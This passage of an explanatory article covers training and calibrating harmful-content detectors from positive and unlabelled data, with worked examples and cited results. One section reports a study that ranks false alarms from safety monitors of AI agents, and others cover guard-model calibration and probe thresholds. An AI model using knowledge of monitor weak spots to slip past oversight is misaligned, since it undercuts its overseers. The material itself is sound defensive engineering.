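Tests of the method used four datasets: images of digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and numerical data, each with 1,000 labelled positives. The unbiased version overfitted on all four, and the non-negative version did not. The non-negative version also beat ordinary training that used a few hundred labelled negatives on three datasets, and roughly matched it on the newsgroup posts. However, positives made up 40% to 50% of each dataset, far more than in ordinary chat traffic.

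### How flagging everything can return

These methods need a value for the base rate, and a bad value can make the detector flag everything again. Kiryo and colleagues used a loss that ranges from 0 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident wrong one. If a detector flags everything with full confidence, C₊ is 0 while U and C₋ are both 1, so the estimated loss is 1 − π. If it flags nothing, the estimated loss is π.

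| Base rate entered | Estimated loss, flagging everything | Estimated loss, flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Flagging everything raises the loss only because of the base rate, π. If training can adjust π along with the detector, it can reduce the non-negative loss to its minimum of zero by setting π to 1 and flagging everything. Chen, Liu and colleagues point this out, and add that choosing π by cross-validation fails in the same way unless the validation data include some negatives. A developer can also cause the problem by setting π too high, for instance by using the share of scams among user reports when the unlabelled pool is ordinary traffic.

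The first row carries the opposite risk. A weak detector may learn to flag nothing, because at a base rate of 1% doing so gives a loss of only 0.01.

Chen, Liu and colleagues propose a loss that doesn't need the base rate:

log(average score in the pool) − (average log score of the known positives)

The first part penalizes high scores on ordinary traffic, and the second is the positives-only loss from earlier. A detector that gives every message the same score has a loss of 0, whatever that score is. If 1% of messages are threats, a detector that scores threats 1 and everything else 0 has a loss of log 0.01, or about −4.6, so flagging everything no longer minimizes the loss. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, so the method's last step is to rescale them so that the highest is 1. This assumes that some content is unmistakably positive.

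Even a well-trained detector can start to flag everything when harmless content changes. In a synthetic example by Bagirov and colleagues, the negatives shifted after training, and a positive-unlabelled SVM misclassified all of them as positive. A one-class SVM, which does not use unlabelled data, was unaffected. Bagirov and colleagues suggest comparing the detector's predictions on the unlabelled training pool with its predictions on newer unlabelled data. A clear difference means the pool is out of date.

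### Estimating or bounding the base rate

If the labelled positives come from the same logs as the pool, Elkan and Noto's c also gives the base rate. With 200 labelled messages among 100,000 and c = 0.2, the base rate is 0.002 / 0.2, or 1%. This doesn't work for a folder of threats from elsewhere, because the folder's size is unrelated to the number of threats in the logs.

Known threats and an unlabelled pool generally can't determine the base rate, since harmless messages may look just like threats. They can provide an upper limit, which Bagirov and colleagues estimate. Suppose 30% of the known threats contain the words "kill you", compared with 0.6% of the pool. If the hidden threats use those words equally often, the base rate can't exceed 0.006 / 0.3 = 2%. If half of the pool's matching messages are jokes, the true rate is 1%. Other kinds of content give other limits. The lowest is the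 most informative, but a limit based on a handful of messages may be low by chance.

Labelling a random sample is more reliable. If 20 of 2,000 sampled messages are threats, the base rate is probably between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The team also gets 1,980 confirmed negatives, which it can use to measure the false-positive rate.

Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with base rates from 20% too low to 20% too high. Underestimates generally hurt performance more than overestimates. On three of the four datasets, overestimates of 10% or 20% worked as well as the true rate or better, perhaps because they counteracted overfitting. Errors in harm detection may be far larger than 20%. The share of violent posts that Chen, Beland and colleagues found on Parler was 13 times the share on Reddit, so a base rate borrowed from another platform could be badly wrong.

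### When the labelled positives aren't typical

The corrections above assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. This is often false for harmful content, because people report what they notice and moderators act first on blatant cases. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) argues that reports of child abuse come only from users who are mature enough to see the value of reporting and aren't under the offender's influence. How useful a report is also depends on how far the grooming has gone before the victim realises. A model trained on such reports will have the same biases.

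Suppose that half of the 1,000 threats in the logs are blatant and half are veiled, and that moderators have labelled 190 of the blatant ones and 10 of the veiled ones. The labelled share is still 20%, but a perfectly fitted detector now gives blatant threats a score of 0.38 and veiled ones 0.02. Dividing by 0.2 turns these into 1.9, which isn't a valid probability, and 0.10, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses every veiled threat.

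The developer would probably get 0.36 rather than 0.2 from averaging the scores of labelled threats, because nearly all of them are blatant. The estimated base rate would then be 0.55% instead of 1%.

The ranking is also wrong. A joke with a 10% chance of being a blatant threat scores 0.038, almost twice as much as a message that is certainly a veiled threat, so any threshold low enough to catch the veiled threats also flags the joke. Subtracting the hidden positives from the loss doesn't fix this. It removes the loss for typical labelled threats, which are blatant, so most veiled threats in the pool still count as negatives.

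### Training for the AUC

If the main aim is a good ranking, a developer can train the detector to maximise the AUC directly. Comparing known positives with the pool instead of with negatives gives

AUC against the pool = (1 − π) × true AUC + π/2

AUC can be estimated by comparing known positives with unlabelled items. At a base rate of π, a share π of these comparisons are between two positives, and each order is equally likely if the known positives are typical of all positives. This moves the measured AUC towards 0.5. A true AUC of 0.88 is measured as 0.876 at a base rate of 1% and as 0.728 at 40%. Any change to the detector that raises the measured AUC also raises the true AUC, so training doesn't require the base rate.

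The same relationship is useful for testing. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that developers can correct ROC and precision-recall curves measured against unlabelled data if they know the base rate. The false-positive rate is

(share of the pool flagged − π × recall) / (1 − π)

If a detector flags 6% of the pool and 80% of held-out threats, and the base rate is 1%, its false-positive rate is about 5.3%. Biased positives would make the recall estimate wrong, but this would change the false-positive rate only slightly when harm is rare.

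Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-Unlabeled Data with Confidence*, extend AUC training to labelled positives that aren't typical. Each labelled positive gets the weight

confidence that it is positive / probability that such an item gets a label

A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled items estimates the denominator. In the example above, each blatant threat would get a weight of 1 / 0.38, or 2.6, and each veiled one a weight of 1 / 0.02, or 50. The 190 blatant threats would then have a total weight of 500, as would the 10 veiled ones, matching their equal numbers in the logs. But a single mistake among the ten veiled threats would have a large effect, and if moderators had labelled none of them, weighting could not correct for their absence.

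The confidence could come from agreement between annotators or from an existing risk score. Kumagai and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, because any score that puts items in the same order as the true probability leads to the same optimal ranking.

They tested the method on 5,000 training items at a time, of which 5% to 20% were positive. Only a tenth of the positives had labels, and some kinds were more likely to have them than others. These are the average AUCs:

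| Dataset | Pool treated as negative | Non-negative estimator | AUC against the pool | Weighted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.858 | 0.820 | 0.883 | 0.898 |
| Clothing | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| House numbers | 0.533 | 0.489 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.801 | 0.482 | 0.862 | 0.864 |
| Diabetes | 0.736 | 0.523 | 0.717 | 0.734 |
| Blood | 0.541 | 0.485 | 0.540 | 0.551 |

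The weighting improved on ordinary AUC training by at most 0.017. In these main tests, the confidence values came from a classifier trained on 10,000 fully labelled items, twice as many as the method used. A team with that many labels could train on them directly. When Kumagai and colleagues replaced the classifier's confidence values with the judgements of several human annotators, weighted training scored 0.599 and ordinary AUC training 0.581 on one dataset. On the other, weighted training scored 0.829 and ordinary AUC training 0.832.

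On five of the six datasets, the non-negative estimator did worse than simply treating the unlabelled pool as negative. Kumagai and colleagues attribute this to the biased labels, but ordinary AUC training also assumes unbiased labels and did much better. The low base rates are probably part of the reason, because a model that flags nothing has a low loss when positives are rare. For a harm detector with a base rate of 1% or less, it makes sense to try treating the pool as negative first and adopt the non-negative estimator only if it does better on a labelled sample.

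### Tests on harmful content

Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017) built a hate-speech detector by bootstrapping, which starts from limited supervision and then trains the model further on its own output from a large collection of unlabelled tweets. They report that it significantly outperformed detectors trained on manually labelled data. Their method did not use the loss corrections described here, so the result is better evidence for using unlabelled content than for any particular formula.

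*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* tests several of these formulas on AI safety data, with the classes reversed. The "positives" are safe records of an AI agent's actions, and the unlabelled pool is a set of alarms from safety monitors. The aim is to find the false alarms so reviewers can clear them first. In the main tests, each method had 40 verified-safe records per setting and ranked a total of 510 alarms, of which 239 were false.

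The labelled examples are biased by design because the monitor accepted all of them and rejected all the records the method has to find. To compensate, the study's method shifts the safe examples towards the monitor's decision boundary and reduces the penalty on alarms that look safe. It then combines the rankings of several models and refines the result using similarities between alarms.

| Method | AUC | False alarms among the first 27 reviewed |
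|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own score | 0.552 | 12.0 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.552 | 12.7 |
| PULDA, the best existing method tested | 0.594 | 17.0 |
| The study's own method | 0.617 | 22.7 |

Almost half of the alarms were false, so a low base rate can't explain why the non-negative estimator was hardly better than the monitor's own score. The bias and small number of the examples are more likely causes. The study's own method found almost twice as many false alarms near the top of the queue, but its AUC of 0.617 is still too low for clearing alarms automatically.

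On the larger set of 4,054 alarms, the method reached an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for PULDA. Reviewing the top 5% of its ranking would uncover 94 false alarms, compared with 66 for PULDA. In the main tests, increasing the number of verified-safe examples from 10 to 80 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.593 to 0.665, a larger gain than the method achieved over PULDA with 40 such examples.

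## What can calibration and a new threshold repair?

Adding negatives and learning from unlabelled content both mean retraining the detector. It is much cheaper to leave the detector alone and change only how it turns logits into scores and verdicts. People often call all of this "calibration", but it covers three different operations:

| Operation | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Flag a message if its logit z exceeds some t other than 0 | Changes verdicts but not scores |
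| Rescaling the scores | Replace z with az + b, where a and b come from labelled examples | Changes scores, and sometimes verdicts |
| Correcting for the base rate | Add a constant that depends on the base rates in training and in use | Changes scores, and sometimes verdicts |

As long as a is positive, none of them changes the order in which the detector ranks messages.

### Moving the threshold

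The detector in the ten-message example flags all ten messages at the default threshold, even though its AUC is 0.88. These are some of the other thresholds an operator could choose:

| Threshold (logit) | Equivalent score | Threats flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 0.500 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3.2 | 0.961 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 4.0 | 0.982 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

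A threshold of 4.0 removes four of the five false positives but misses one threat. The AUC is 0.88 in every row. No threshold catches all five threats with fewer than two false positives, because two harmless messages (logits 4.4 and 3.9) score higher than the lowest-scoring threat (3.5).

The operator needs logits or unrounded scores to do this, because the threat with a logit of 4.1 and the harmless message with a logit of 3.9 both have scores that round to 0.98.

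### Rescaling the scores

Platt scaling (Platt, 1999) replaces each logit z with az + b before converting it to a score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a and b can be chosen to minimise cross-entropy loss on labelled examples kept out of training, while the network's parameters stay fixed.

For the ten messages, the best values are a ≈ 1.95 and b ≈ −7.73. The score of the strongest threat barely changes, from 0.998 to 0.98, but the score of the weakest harmless message falls from 0.90 to 0.03. The new score equals 0.5 where az + b = 0, which is at a logit of 3.96. At the default threshold, the rescaled detector therefore flags the same five messages as the old one did with a threshold of 4.0. (Ten messages are far too few for a real fit.)

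Temperature scaling is a simpler method that divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a "special case" of Platt scaling with b = 0. A positive logit divided by a positive number is still positive, so every message that scored above 0.5 still does. The best temperature for the ten messages, about 11, compresses their scores into the range from 0.55 to 0.63, and the detector still flags all ten. In the Safety-Flag tests, Hu used temperature scaling to cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

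Temperature scaling works well for a network that is too confident in both directions. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce one image classifier's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A detector trained only on positive examples is too confident in only one direction, so it needs the shift b.

Neither calibration nor a new threshold can improve the ranking of messages. A strictly increasing rescaling of the logits keeps the messages in the same order, so any harmless message that scored above a harmful one still does.

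Isotonic regression, another common method, can appear to break this rule. It fits a function that never decreases but may be flat in places. For the ten messages, it gives the three highest-scoring threats a score of 1, the three lowest-scoring harmless messages a score of 0, and the four messages in between a score of 0.5. The AUC rises from 0.88 to 0.92, but only because three wrongly ordered pairs and one correctly ordered pair have become ties. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, warns that isotonic regression can change the AUC through ties and recommends the sigmoid method (Platt scaling) for keeping the ranking. It also advises using isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 examples.

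All these methods need examples of both classes. If a developer fits Platt scaling to held-out threats alone, the loss keeps falling as b grows, the same problem that made the detector flag everything. Temperature scaling fails similarly. When every example is a threat with a positive logit, the loss is lowest as T approaches zero, which pushes every score closer to 1.

### Correcting for a different base rate

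A detector's scores also depend on the class mix in its training data. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker point out that if this mix differs from the mix in real data, the classifier's probability estimates aren't valid for real data.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is a threat equal the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by a factor that depends on its content. If threats look the same in training and in use, and so do harmless messages, only the starting odds need replacing. On the logit scale, this means adding

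log(π_use / (1 − π_use)) − log(π_train / (1 − π_train))

to every logit, where π_train and π_use are the base rates in training and in use. If the developer used class weights, π_train is the weighted share of positives.

For a base rate of 1% in use, the correction is:

| Positives in training | Added to every logit |
|---|---|
| 50% | −4.6 |
| 95% | −7.5 |
| 99.9% | −11.5 |
| 100% | −∞ |

For a detector trained on 95% positives, a message's logit of 6 would drop to −1.5, and its score would fall from 0.998 to 0.18.

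With 100% positives, the formula requires subtracting infinity, which would reduce every score to zero. The detector's actual logits are finite only because training stopped. The one-parameter detector described earlier had a bias of 1.17 after three steps and 4.6 after a hundred, with the same training mix. The developer therefore can't calculate the correct shift from the class mix and has to measure it using negatives.

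Once a detector has been calibrated on both classes, the correction works, but it can make the default threshold useless. The Platt scores above suit an equal mix of the two classes. At a base rate of 1%, the correction is −4.6, and even the strongest of the ten threats then scores only 0.35, so the detector would flag nothing at the default threshold.

That may be an accurate estimate of the probability, but it doesn't mean the message should be ignored. Flagging is worthwhile if

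score × cost of a missed threat > (1 − score) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on the corrected score should be 0.01. The detector then flags the same five messages as before.

### Setting the threshold from harmless scores

Many operators would rather choose a false-positive rate than quantify the harm of a missed threat. They can score a set of harmless messages, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that the desired share falls above it. With 1,000 harmless messages and a target of 1%, ten should score above the threshold.

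The harmless messages used to set the threshold must not come from the training data. A detector tends to score harmless messages it trained on lower than new ones, so a threshold based on the training messages would be too low and would flag more harmless content than intended.

Even with new messages, the simple method exceeds its false-positive limit about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each to allow 5% false positives. Only about half of the thresholds kept the actual rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

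Their solution is to choose a higher threshold, with a margin for bad luck. Suppose a threshold's true false-positive rate is α. The chance that none of n independent harmless messages scores above it is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, a developer who puts the threshold at the highest harmless score needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

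This gives the minimum of 299 harmless messages for a 1% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target mentioned earlier. At the minimum, however, a single unusual message sets the threshold, and the detector may miss many threats as a result. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. For a 1% target with 95% confidence, the binomial distribution gives these limits:

| Held-out harmless messages | Number allowed above the threshold | Share |
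|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

A 0.1% target requires about ten times as many harmless messages as a 1% target for the same limits. A reasonable minimum is therefore a few thousand harmless messages for a 1% target and tens of thousands for a 0.1% target.

The sample should also be free of threats. If 1% of messages are threats, a team that takes 1,000 messages from its logs without reading them may include about ten. If those ten have the highest scores, a threshold set so that only four messages score above it will miss six of them. Reading the 50 or so top-scoring messages and removing the threats mostly solves this problem, since threats with lower scores hardly affect the threshold.

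The guarantee assumes that the messages are independent and come from the same source as future traffic. In practice, the false-positive rate can be well above its target. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, set thresholds for six monitors that detect harmful chatbot responses, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. On test data, the four monitors that read the chatbot's internal activations had rates between 2.5% and 6.8%, and the two that read the text had rates of 0.2% and 2.1%. Five of the six exceeded the target even though all six ranked responses well, with AUCs of at least 0.965. A calibration set that was too small or not quite like the test data could explain these differences.

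### How well calibrated are guard models?

The guard models that companies use to screen chatbot prompts and responses are trained on many negative examples, but their scores are still unreliable as probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The best-calibrated guard for user prompts, WildGuard, had an average calibration error of 14.4%, and the best for chatbot responses, MD-Judge, had 11.4%. Several guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

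Some detectors classified well but were poorly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Lek and colleagues also found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers they tested, but had less reliable confidence estimates than the team's own model.

Liu and colleagues then tried temperature scaling. They had no separate calibration data for most benchmarks, so they fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and used it on every benchmark. Average calibration error on prompts fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for two of the six guards it didn't fall at all. Hu's much larger improvements came from fitting the temperature on one half of a pooled dataset and testing it on the other. Both studies used the same method, so the match between calibration and test data probably explains much of the difference, although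 the models differed too.

Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that don't need labels. One, contextual calibration, gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats the guard's answer as its built-in bias. It then subtracts that answer's logit from the logit for every other input. This lowered the average calibration error on prompts for five of the six guards, by up to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

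WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method raised the logit for "harmful" by 5.3 on every prompt. This increased the calibration error from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which contains both harmful and harmless text. Testing only on harmful prompts would have made the method look almost perfect, because the error fell from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1% on two benchmarks that contain only such prompts.

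A positives-only detector would probably give a blank message a high logit, so contextual calibration would lower the logits of other messages. If the blank's logit were 3.5, the detector would flag four of the five threats and two of the five harmless messages in the ten-message example. A team with no negative examples could use this as a stopgap, but it could not check the result, and a blank message may not represent ordinary messages well.

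Batch calibration, the other label-free method, compares each score with the average score in a batch of unlabelled messages. It repaired most of the collapsed diffusion models discussed earlier. In a harm detector, though, it in effect flags every message that scores above average, which could be a large share of the traffic even when only 1% of messages are harmful. Liu and colleagues found that batch calibration raised the average error on prompts for all six guards, and they suspect that differences in class mix between datasets caused this.

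### How calibration can create the fault

A detector trained on both classes can start flagging everything if its developers calibrate it on positives. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe this happening to their own Polish-language detector, which scores text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

One evaluation compared Baszta with an existing detector, Sójka, on a benchmark of 520 adversarial prompts, 505 of which were labelled as crime. It used part of the benchmark to choose a temperature and a threshold for each category, and the rest for testing. For crime, the resulting threshold was 0.025 and the temperature was 4.3. A typical safe text had a crime logit of about −3.3, which gives a score of 0.04 without temperature scaling. Dividing the logit by 4.3 raised the score to about 0.3, far above the threshold, so Baszta flagged every safe text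 as crime.

This didn't show on the benchmark because it had almost no negatives for crime. Górski and colleagues kept the detector's parameters the same but chose new settings using 2,297 texts from a more balanced collection. This reduced the share of safe texts with at least one flag from 100% to 5.5%, though the true rate may be somewhat higher because a small part of the collection also appeared in the training data. The new settings also lowered the average F1 across categories on the adversarial benchmark from 0.70 to 0.50.

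Threshold tuning also distorted the comparison with Sójka. At first, Baszta had tuned thresholds while Sójka used the default of 0.5. Górski and colleagues then tuned both on the same data:

| | Baszta | Sójka |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 across categories, only Baszta tuned | 0.699 | 0.619 |
| Average F1 across categories, both tuned | 0.712 | 0.782 |
| F1 over all decisions pooled, only Baszta tuned | 0.927 | 0.582 |
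| F1 over all decisions pooled, both tuned | 0.929 | 0.903 |

Baszta's lead in average F1 disappeared, and the uncertainty was too large to tell which detector scored higher. Its lead in pooled F1 shrank from 0.345 to 0.026. Even that remaining lead means little, because a detector that labelled every prompt as crime and nothing else would have a pooled F1 of 0.910. Anyone comparing a repaired detector with another one should therefore give both the same chance to set a threshold.

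Calibration may also fail to carry over to new kinds of content. In an earlier version of Baszta, self-harm examples scored an average of 0.81 on familiar data but 0.27 on the adversarial prompts, although the AUC there was still 0.94. Platt scaling fitted on the familiar data recovered very little of the lost performance.

### When the threshold goes out of date

A good threshold can stop working after the language model is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors that read a language model's internal activations. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the detector or threshold.

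The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. These two had the largest changes in each direction:

| | Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.01% to 15.12% | Fell by about 95% |
| Recall | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| AUC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

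An operator who monitored only the AUC would have noticed almost nothing in either case. After the first update, the detector caught twice as many harmful prompts, mainly because it flagged more of everything, so an operator who monitored only recall might have mistaken the change for an improvement. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts again, recall was 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update.

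Resetting the threshold didn't require new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and recalculated the threshold from the new scores. In all nine comparisons from the first part of the study, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. A team that has collected harmless messages should therefore keep them and rescore them after every update.

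### A new threshold or retraining?

The choice depends mainly on how much harm the detector catches at a false-positive rate the service can handle. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, including 1,000 threats, and its reviewers can read 2,000 flagged messages. To catch 800 of the threats, the detector can raise at most 1,200 false alarms among the 99,000 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of about 1.2%.

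The team should use one set of harmless messages to set the threshold for that rate, then measure recall on held-out threats and the false-positive rate on a second harmless set. If recall is about 80%, a new threshold is enough. If it is 30%, the detector ranks too many harmless messages above threats, which neither a new threshold nor rescaling can fix.

| Measurement | What to do |
|---|---|
| Recall is high enough at the affordable false-positive rate | Move the threshold |
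| Recall is too low, and many scores are tied | Get the logits and measure again |
| Recall is too low, and few scores are tied | Retrain with negatives |
| The overall false-positive rate is fine, but one kind of harmless message accounts for most of the errors | Retrain with near-miss negatives of that kind |
| The false-positive rate changed after an update, but recall at the affordable rate did not | Re-set the threshold on rescored harmless messages |
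| The verdicts are good, but the scores don't match how often messages are harmful | Use Platt scaling, then correct for the base rate |

If the AUC calculated from the detector's logits is near 0.5, a new threshold won't fix the detector. Even a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a new threshold will work, so the team still has to measure recall at the false-positive rate it can tolerate.

Even to move the threshold of a positives-only detector, a team needs at least several hundred negatives to set the threshold and more to test it. Once it has a way of collecting them, gathering extra ones for training may not take much more work. It makes sense to move the threshold first, which takes minutes and stops most of the false alarms if the ranking is good, then retrain if recall at the new threshold is too low. Retraining changes the logits, so the team must then set the threshold again, using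 harmless messages that the new detector hasn't trained on.
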